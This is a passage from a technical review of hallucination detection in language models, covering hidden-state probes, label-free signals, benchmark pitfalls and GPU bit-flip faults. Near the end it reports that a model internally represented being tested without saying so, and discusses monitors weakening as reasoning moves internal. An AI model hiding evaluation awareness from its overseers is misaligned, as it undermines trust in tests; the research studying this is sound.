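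Errors that a model repeats seem to be harder to detect from hidden states too. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise the pattern of those answers from the greedy answer's hidden states. The probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These figures are discouraging, but they don't directly measure how well a probe catches repeated errors, because each probe had to distinguish its pattern from all the others.

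A probe could often pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gave. When Orgad and colleagues used it to choose among the 30 samples, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model had not favoured the right answer. The hidden states therefore contained information about correctness that had little influence on what the model wrote.

### Labelling a long answer

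A page of legal history may have fifty decisive words or phrases, compared with one in a short answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented details while the model is still writing. They focused on entities, which include names, dates, places, quantities and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so each token can have its own label. Claims are harder to match to tokens because splitting a text into claims usually means rewording it.

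The researchers gave the models over 20,000 prompts about general topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases, and asked for as many specific details as possible so that the texts would contain many entities. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then listed the entities in each text and marked each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. A program discarded any entity that did not appear word for word in the text, because the labelling model sometimes invented entities.

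Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in two main ways. First, a person independently checked 50 labels by searching the web and agreed with 84% of them. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. Second, they planted 904 errors in 100 texts based on Wikipedia. The labeling procedure caught 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It never marked a planted error as correct after checking it. It missed the other 175 because they were not in its lists of entities, so they would have entered the training data as correct text.

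### Training on tokens and spans

An entity's label covers all its tokens, though often only one of them is wrong. If someone was born in 2001 and the model writes "born in 2002", the mistake may lie entirely in the final token, "02". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \ell\bigl(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss used in logistic regression, $p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The second sum runs over the entities $s$, each with its own label $y_s$, and uses only the highest token score in each entity.

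Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their unweighted token losses add up to 6.3, mostly because of the harmless first three. The span loss is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. For a correct entity, the span loss is low only if all its tokens score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the most informative ones.

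The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 elsewhere. This keeps the many easy tokens from dominating the loss and reduces the penalty when the probe flags an error that the labelling missed.

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes that read a layer 95% of the way through the network. They also trained a stronger version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights trained together with the probe in the layers below it. Adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers also tested a penalty on changes to its token probabilities. With this penalty, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave answers about as good as before, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.89.

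### Results on long answers

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains long factual answers, and HealthBench contains long medical answers to prompts not used in training. For entropy and perplexity, an entity's score is the highest value among its tokens.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
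| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probe with adapters has a large advantage on long answers. With a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities, it caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact, compared with 30% for token entropy. In an answer with 80 correct and 20 hallucinated entities, the probe would find about 14 of the hallucinated ones and token entropy would find six, with eight false alarms each.

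On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama, however, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. The trivia scores are all high partly because the test left out questions that the model got right in some of five attempts and wrong in others.

The comparison probably slightly understates how well semantic entropy can perform. To score an entity, the researchers had the model continue ten times from the text just before it and grouped the continuations by meaning. These continuations can differ in topic and share any mistakes in that earlier text. Comparing whole texts, as Fan and colleagues did with biographies, would have been a stronger baseline, though much slower.

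Errors in the labels also limit how well any detector can appear to perform. If 16% of the labels were wrong at random, Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula implies that a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of about 0.84, yet the probes scored higher. Either the labels are more accurate than the 50-item check suggests, or the probes have partly learned the labelling model's systematic errors, since the same model labelled the training and test data. Relabelling some of the test data with Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by about 0.01, but Opus 4 is closely related to the labelling model and may well make the same errors.

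Asking the models about their own text did not work nearly as well. When the researchers pointed to a sentence and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Training the models to answer this question barely helped.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes ready for use. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, they tried stopping the 70-billion-parameter Llama as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got under 30% of those right. The monitor raised this accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The method also has difficulty detecting errors that connect real entities incorrectly, where no single name or date is false.

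### Transfer between texts, models and tasks

When tested on trivia, a probe trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on trivia. A probe trained on trivia transferred less well to long answers, with a gap of about 0.10 that more trivia examples didn't close. This is unfortunate, because short answers are far easier to label.

Probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on answers from the probe's own model. Larger models made better detectors, and their text was harder to check. The probes may therefore depend more on whether the reading model has information that fits the entity than on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. This would explain why a small model has trouble checking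 a large one.

The mathematics results are the most surprising, since the training data contained only labelled entities. Each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it. On the larger Llama, the linear probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.86. On the smaller one, semantic entropy and the linear probe both reached 0.85.

### Shortcuts and new data

Detectors have transferred much worse in other tests. Dubanowska and colleagues examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models write from source material and people mark anything the material does not support. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text outputs contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

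A rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else gets an AUROC of 0.71 without checking any facts. SAPLMA scored 0.70, a semantic entropy probe 0.71, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate method based on internal signals, between 0.73 and 0.75. The data-to-text task is easy to recognise because its structured data has a distinctive format, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the task perfectly.

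An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled data but only 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks. Pooling also raised scores on the SALT benchmark.

When Dubanowska and colleagues moved the detectors from RAGTruth to another dataset, SQuAD, the overall AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. They conclude that general hallucination detectors don't yet transfer to new data, and recommend narrower targets, such as whether a model has information about a given entity.

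Orgad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ten datasets. Most of their probes did better than chance on datasets they had not been trained on, but they rarely beat a method that needs no training, which uses the lowest logit among the answer tokens. The probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. These results overstate how well the probes transferred, because a probe that ranked answers in exactly the wrong order counted as a success.

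Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred much better because they were trained on about 25,000 examples covering many subjects, with labels that marked the faulty words, which leaves less room for shortcuts at the level of the whole response. But the tests were also easier in one respect, since HealthBench changed the subject but kept the same type of error and labelling procedure. Mathematics is a harder test, and the results there are good evidence that the probes learned more than a list of suspicious-looking entities, though they don't show that the probes would detect a summary that contradicts its source.

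Giving the detector less information may also help. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise each token by three numbers: how widely its hidden states spread across the layers, how much they vary in direction, and the entropy of the softmax output. A small network then processes these numbers token by token. They contain much less information about the topic or format than the 4,000 numbers in a hidden state. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for SAPLMA and 0.67 for token entropy. Srey and colleagues report that it also transfers better to new datasets.

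### Whether simple probes are enough

Many newer detectors use more complicated designs than a linear probe, and it isn't clear that this helps. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared designs on prewritten right and wrong responses, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights averaged an AUROC of 0.952. None of twelve more complicated designs did better, and a small neural network changed the result by at most 0.002.

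They attribute this to a shift in the average hidden state. Subtracting the average for correct responses from the average for wrong ones gives a single direction, and a response's position along it was enough for an AUROC of 0.83. Detection fell to chance when this direction was removed, but that is almost guaranteed for a linear probe because the two groups then have the same average. The comparison with the neural network is better evidence that the boundary is almost flat.

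The 0.952 is little evidence of how well the method would monitor a model as it writes. In a small test with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues applied the direction learned from prewritten answers to answers a model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The directions for different datasets were also nearly at right angles, which fits the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues and Dubanowska and colleagues found. A simple probe may therefore be enough for one kind of data, but it needs new labelled examples for another.

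*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) did find an advantage for a small neural network over a linear probe. Using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and entity labels made by Obeso and colleagues' procedure, Liang and Wang report an AUROC on LongFact of 0.953 for the network and 0.902 for the linear probe. The share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The paper also gives the same four digits for AUROC and accuracy for each detector, which suggests a mistake in the table, so this is weak evidence against the linear probe.

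Combining layers is a more promising refinement. *HalluTracer* (2026), by Guo, Wu and colleagues, trains a linear probe for every layer and averages their outputs before applying the sigmoid. This did better than choosing the best single layer and had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Learning a weight for each layer added at most 0.007 to the AUROC and could reduce performance when there were few training examples. The probes read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. In three of the four benchmarks, the prompt already contained the statement to be judged, so only the fourth tests whether the method can predict errors in the model's own answers.

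### Checking text from closed models

Training a probe requires access to the model's hidden states, which the company running a commercial model has but its customers don't. Results from Obeso and colleagues suggest that customers could instead pass the finished text through an open model and probe that model's hidden states. This requires running a second model, which may lack the knowledge to check a stronger one.

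The lack of knowledge matters less when a detector checks a text against documents supplied to the model. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) run an open model over the same answer twice, once with the documents and once without. They train a small network on the difference between the two hidden states at each token, on the assumption that the documents should affect supported words more than invented ones. The method found hallucinated tokens better than the others compared, on two datasets and with three open models. On RAGTruth they used only the question-answering task, so the detector could not do well just by recognising which task a text came from.

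Detectors can also work without hidden states. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) represents each word with 33 features, including its overlap with the source document, whether the sentence follows from the source, and how probable the word is according to a small outside model. On RAGTruth, logistic regression on single words had an AUROC of 0.73, and a network that processes the whole sequence reached 0.84. Neighbouring words help because hallucinations come in runs. After a hallucinated word, the next is hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported word. The data pool RAGTruth's three tasks, so recognising the task may account for part of the score.

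This also helps explain why token entropy detects errors so poorly in long text. Itkin cites a study of RAGTruth by Snel and Oh (2025), in which entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC near 0.8 but was close to chance on the tokens after it.

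## Internal signals read without labelled errors

Probes need labelled answers and often fail on text unlike their training data. Some detectors are meant to avoid both problems because their designers choose in advance which internal signal to measure and which values count as suspicious. So far these detectors have mostly detected errors less well than probes, although flaws in the largest comparison probably put several of them at a disadvantage.

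### Spread across repeated answers

Semantic entropy compares the meanings of several sampled answers. INSIDE, a detector from 2024, compares their hidden states instead. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describe its score as the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of the hidden states' covariance matrix:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\lambda_i$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the hidden states along one of $m$ independent directions. Suppose a model answers a question four times, and the hidden states are (1.0, 2.0), (1.1, 2.0), (1.0, 2.1) and (1.1, 2.1). The variance is 0.0025 in both directions and the score is −6.0. If the four states formed a square with sides of 2 instead of 0.1, both variances would be 1 and the score would be 0. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and only a few answers are sampled, so many eigenvalues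 are zero and programs have to add a small constant before taking logarithms.

The method needs several answers, but it doesn't need training or a second model to compare meanings. It allows degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups. Like semantic entropy, it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, its highest AUROC was only 0.59.

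### Attention, layers and logits

Other signals need only one answer. When a model writes from a source document, a monitor can measure how much attention each new token pays to that document:

$$a_t = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{source}} A_{t,j}$$

Here $A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to position $j$, and the weights over all positions add up to one. Low attention to the source may mean that the model is writing from memory. But a word like "however" needs little from the source, and a number copied from the wrong row of a table may still show high attention to it.

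Attention to earlier tokens in the answer can also be used to detect errors without training on labelled errors. In the TAD evaluation, a fixed rule based on this attention did much worse than a regression trained on attention weights, so attention seems to contain useful information that simple rules don't extract.

A monitor can also measure how much the hidden state changes between layers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version of a detector called HalluShift uses the cosine similarity between a layer 60% of the way through the network and one at 85%:

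$$\text{score} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\mathbf{h}^{(0.6L)}, \mathbf{h}^{(0.85L)}\bigr)$$

The score is zero if the two states point in the same direction. It might track errors because later layers may have to change the state more if earlier ones have not determined an answer. On the HaluBench dataset, however, the AUROC was 0.31, so larger changes were more common in correct responses. Reversing the score would give 0.69, but a developer would need labelled answers to know to reverse it.

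Raw logits retain the overall level that softmax discards. A natural measure of this level is $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and adding it to a token's log-probability gives the token's logit. In Orgad and colleagues' tests, the lowest logit among the answer tokens detected errors fairly well, but that score combines probability and level, so we can't tell how much the level contributed.

### Whether the model recognises a name

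Models often invent facts about a person or work when they have little information about it, so a signal of whether the model recognises a name could give an early warning. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such signals in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024).

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

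$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and an activity $a_j$, which is zero for nearly all features at any one token. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every hidden state. Training an autoencoder requires hidden states from a lot of text but no labels.

To find the relevant features, Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they then computed a separation score:

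$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of entities on which the feature was active. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones, so $s$ is 0.75. A monitor that checks only whether the feature is active would distinguish unknown from known entities with an AUROC of $(1+s)/2$, or 0.875. To find a feature that works across subjects, they chose the one with the best score on its worst entity type. The best features were in the middle layers.

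The chosen feature for unknown entities was active on "Wilson Brown", a player the researchers invented, and on "20 Angry Men". The chosen feature for known entities was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, features for unknown entities were active more often and features for known entities less often, as expected.

These features also affect what the model writes. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals on unknown entities and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

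Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Some of these heads normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. The unknown-entity features reduced these heads' attention to the entity, which gives attention-based detectors a plausible basis.

The method still needs some labels, because sorting the entities requires checking the model's answers. Recognising an entity also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model may recognise a player and still give the wrong birth year, or recognise the Great Wall and repeat the myth that it is visible from the Moon. Ferrando and colleagues report separate features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers.

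### Directions for doubt

Braun and colleagues started from words that express doubt or certainty instead of from examples. They sorted the words into four groups, covering ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They found the directions in a middle layer that correspond to these words using the Jacobian lens, a technique that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens measures how a small change in a middle layer's hidden state affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. For each group, Braun and colleagues subtracted the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words.

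Their score for a reasoning model multiplies two numbers:

$$S = A\,\overline{H}$$

$A$ is computed from the hidden state at the token that ends the model's reasoning, and is larger when that state points towards one or more of the four kinds of doubt. $\overline{H}$ is the average token entropy over the reasoning. Computing the score requires no labelled answers or extra samples. Braun and colleagues tested it on three recent reasoning models and four benchmarks covering mathematics, trivia and questions from many academic subjects.

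| Score | AUROC | AUROC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens generated | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Direction trained on labelled data | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mean entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Doubt signal and entropy combined | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Length alone does well in this table because models write more on hard questions, so any monitor in the table could score well just by measuring length. The last column corrects for this by comparing only answers of similar length. There, the doubt signal alone averaged 0.67, about the same as entropy, and combining the two helped on all three models.

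The gain is consistent but modest. Better readings of the hidden states might help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report a lens that recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier ones.

The signals differ in what a developer must provide:

| Signal | Answers needed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of hidden states | Several | None |
| Attention to the source or earlier tokens | One | None |
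| Change between layers | One | None |
| Raw logits | One | None |
| Entity recognition | One | A trained autoencoder, and entities sorted into known and unknown |
| Directions for doubt | One | The Jacobian lens, fitted on unlabelled text |

### A comparison of 22 detectors

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors using 12 models and six datasets. They ran all 22 detectors on only one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They ran only three or four detectors on each of the other 11 models, using two datasets, so most of the comparison between methods depends on Llama 3.3.

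Their most useful contribution is a check for datasets that give away the answer. In four of the six datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. The check compares the words of the answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words, without using the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of general questions, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. DRIFT, their own probe, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question.

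A high AUROC on HaluEval is therefore poor evidence that a detector would work in practice. However, the control has the reference answer, which a real monitor lacks, and it shows only that a detector could succeed from wording alone. SAPLMA, the early probe from the previous section, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval.

The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 on TruthfulQA and on the two datasets whose prompts didn't contain the answers.

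| Method | Trained on labelled errors | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a probe on one layer | Yes | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT, a probe on differences between layers | Yes | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Probe on variance across ten samples | Apparently | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Probe trained on deliberately corrupted text | No | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| MIND, a network trained to predict high entropy | No | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
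| INSIDE | No | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | No | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Average log-probability | No | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Text-only control | No | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes work on HaluBench while label-free methods stay near chance, and that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. For token log-probabilities, they report AUROCs of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth. These differ slightly from the values in the table but are just as close to chance.

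The result for supervised probes on HaluBench held up well across models. DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 over all twelve models, against 0.56 for a method that checks whether ten samples contradict the response. A probe given the hidden states from several layers also averaged 0.88, so measuring the change between layers added little. This makes sense, since a linear probe can compute the differences itself if they are useful.

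The other conclusions don't match the table. Several label-free methods scored about 0.67 on HaluBench. Even with 100 test responses, guessing would score that high less than 1% of the time. The text-only control still did better, at 0.77, so HaluBench also contains clues in the wording. However, a diagram in the paper puts this control at about 0.50. On RAGTruth, the probe on variance across samples scored 0.78, far outside the stated range, and a method called PRISM scored 0.39. The paper's full results repeat both figures. Either one method worked fairly well on RAGTruth or the table contains a mistake.

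The same variance probe scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to the model repeating common myths consistently, which gives wrong answers low variance. But a probe trained on labelled answers should have learned to treat low variance as a sign of error. The way the data was split may explain the score better. The dataset has 817 questions, each with one correct and one false answer. Variance across new samples probably depends only on the question, so both answers would have the same features. If one answer was in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe that had memorised the first answer's label would predict the wrong label for the second.

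The RAGTruth results are also less precise than they look. The test set contained 100 of the 500 responses, and about 31 of those 100 had hallucinations. On a set this small, a detector that guesses at random would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. A probe that scores 0.46 could therefore still have a weak ability to find errors.

### Who wrote the text

The comparison has a more serious problem for methods that measure uncertainty, because the models being tested almost certainly didn't write the responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fed each prompt and response to the models and read the resulting hidden states. They don't name the model that wrote the responses in RAGTruth and HaluBench, but both datasets appeared before Llama 3.3, and their labels apply to fixed responses.

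Suppose another model wrongly wrote that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven. If Llama is asked the same question ten times, it may answer "Hartford" every time. INSIDE would then measure a small spread and give a low uncertainty score. That score correctly describes Llama's answers, but the test compares it with a label for the other model's wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.50 in this test is therefore weak evidence of how well INSIDE detects errors in a model's own answers.

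Log-probabilities have a similar problem, because Llama's probability for a word in someone else's text measures how well Llama predicts that word, not how uncertain the writer was. This can still help detect errors if Llama has the right information, but it isn't softmax-output monitoring as defined in this report. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite the chance-level results as evidence that models give wrong tokens high probability, which may be right, but the test is only weak evidence for it.

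Supervised probes are less affected because they can learn to detect whether a text fits the reading model's information, and Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked on other models' answers. The setup therefore favours probes over measures of uncertainty. A fair comparison would label responses that each model wrote itself. Braun and colleagues did this, and the label-free score beat the supervised one. Probes are also still practical for a narrow task, since DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best results on TruthfulQA with about 250 labelled examples.

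### What an average over the response can hide

DRIFT averages the hidden states over the whole response before scoring it:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. If a response of 200 tokens contains one invented name of four tokens, those tokens contribute only 2% of the average. If they shift the hidden state by 1 in the direction that the probe uses, the average moves by 0.02, which ordinary differences between responses could easily hide.

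This may partly explain why the probes failed on RAGTruth, where a long response can contain one unsupported phrase. It can't be the only reason, because SAPLMA reads the last token instead of an average and did no better. The last token, however, may contain little information about a mistake made a hundred words earlier.

Other results suggest that internal signals can probably detect errors in RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe did better than chance on every RAGTruth task, and Furumai and colleagues' method located hallucinated tokens in one of them. Scoring smaller pieces of output is also difficult, however. Klassert found that hidden-state probes could reach an AUROC of 0.90 for whole programs but were much less successful at picking out faulty lines from a mixture of correct and incorrect programs.

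### Detectors that rely on the final answer

A detector for long reasoning can also appear to find faulty steps when it is mainly comparing final answers. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) designed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. FORCE replaces the final answer in each response with the correct one, in a uniform format. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Both tests leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged and keep each response's original label of right or wrong, so a detector that assesses the reasoning should still work.

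They applied the tests to eight detectors that compare ten sampled responses, using five models and four benchmarks. One detector, RACE, combines agreement between reasoning paths with agreement between answers. Another, TRACT, which the researchers developed themselves, uses simple features of the text, such as the number of self-directed questions, whether hedging words become more frequent, and whether the samples use similar words halfway through and at the end. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

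| Detector, model and task | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, Gemma 3, tracking objects | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| RACE, Gemma 3, graduate-level science | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy, Nemotron, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| TRACT, Gemma 3, graduate-level science | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TRACT, Nova Pro, tracking objects | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The large swings for RACE are a good reason to doubt that it mainly evaluates reasoning. The result for semantic entropy is less damaging. Semantic entropy groups answers, so it has nothing to compare when every response has the same final answer, and chance performance under FORCE is almost guaranteed. This is a fault only if someone presents the method as a check on the reasoning.

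TRACT's stability is also partly by design, because it ignores the announcement steps that the tests change. Its last row shows that a stable detector can still be useless. REMOVE deletes "Final answer: 12" but leaves an earlier sentence such as "Therefore, the remaining amount is 12", so a detector can still compare answers. This could explain why semantic entropy does so well after the deletion.

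Even so, TRACT seems to capture something that comparing answers misses. Combining it with the best of the other detectors for each model raised its average AUROC on unedited responses by 0.05 to 0.20. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best partner after seeing the results.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested only detectors that read text, but hidden states near the end of the reasoning can also contain the final answer. Braun and colleagues' doubt signal comes from that position. Researchers could test it the same way by editing the reasoning and rerunning the model on the edited text.

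### Translating hidden states into text

A single uncertainty score doesn't tell a reader what the model is uncertain about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead translate hidden states into ordinary language. They start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a hidden state in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

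$$\mathbf{h} \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{h}} \approx \mathbf{h}$$

Nobody has to write example descriptions or label errors. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in the descriptions where the model represented that it was being tested but did not write this down. They checked such findings with other methods.

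The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could include a false detail as long as the reconstruction is good. The translator is itself a language model, and its output may also need checking. Running it on every token would also take a lot of compute, since a 500-token answer would need 500 descriptions.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, now treats such tools as part of its practical safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This trend would also affect softmax-output monitoring, because a step the model never writes down has no token probabilities of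 its own.

Lindsey thinks the trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team is focusing on unwanted behaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal, not on wrong dates or names. A translation of the hidden state could help with factual errors when that state encodes doubt that the text leaves out. If the model has learned a falsehood, an accurate translation would probably repeat it.

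## Hardware faults and corrupted weights during text generation

A hardware fault changes a model's computation, whereas a model that has learned a falsehood computes its wrong answer normally. Detecting a learned falsehood requires information about the world, but detecting a fault only requires knowing what the same model would have computed on sound hardware, which a second run or some extra arithmetic can often show. Because many faults produce text that looks like an ordinary answer, the most reliable checks examine the machine's memory and calculations.

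### How one bit changes a number

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

$$(-1)^{s}\times 2^{\,e-127}\times\left(1+\frac{f}{2^{23}}\right)$$

where $s$, $e$ and $f$ are the sign, exponent and fraction read as whole numbers. For 0.2, the exponent is 124 and the last factor is 1.6, since $2^{-3}$ × 1.6 = 0.2. The table shows what a single flip does to it.

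| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.2 |
| First exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Second exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| First fraction bit | 0.1375 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.2, to seven decimal places |

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, observed a value jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷ in a graphics processor (GPU) running a language model. Later instructions carried the huge value into other results.

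Few flips are this harmful. The first exponent bit is 0 for any weight smaller than 2, so flipping it multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. The next few bits are nearly always 1, and flipping one of them shrinks the weight towards zero, which rarely matters in a model with millions of weights. The damage also depends on the number format. The 16-bit format float16 has five exponent bits, so the worst flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, so the worst flip multiplies a small weight by $2^{128}$, as in the 32-bit format. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that models recovered best from flips in integer formats and worst from flips in bfloat16.

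Chai and colleagues injected faults into the instructions of six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. About 78% of single faults had no effect on the output. The others either crashed the program, usually because of an invalid memory address, or silently changed the text. When they injected eight faults per run, only 14% of runs were unaffected.

### From a wrong number to wrong text

Normalisation, which rescales a hidden state between layers, can spread an error in one number to all the others. Suppose a hidden state has 4,000 numbers of about size 1, and a fault turns one of them into 10,000. Many models normalise by dividing by the root mean square, which the fault raises from about 1 to about 158. The other 3,999 numbers shrink to about 0.006, and the next calculation loses most of the information they carried.

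In *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models*, Zhu, Conde and colleagues (2024) flipped bits in T5, which they used to summarise news articles. Some flips of the first exponent bit made the normalisation overflow and output zeros, so T5 wrote the same thing for every article. This was a string of "the" and word fragments when the fault was in the part that writes the summary, and a set of readable but irrelevant headlines, such as "What's New in New York City?", when it was in the part that reads the article. Flips from 0 to 1 in the next three exponent bits mostly produced random strings, and in the fifth they produced grammatical mistakes.

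### Where and when faults do most damage

Huang and colleagues injected faults into three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on 13 tasks. One of them, Phi, answered 84% of a set of yes/no questions correctly without faults. A fault in one calculation lowered this to 83% if it occurred while the model was reading the prompt and 79% if it occurred while the model was computing the first token. Later faults had no effect, partly because the first token was the whole answer, but early faults were also harder to recover from in longer solutions. In one mathematics problem, faults at most of the positions tested did no harm, but faults at two of them lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues think these two positions probably hold tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in the calculation.

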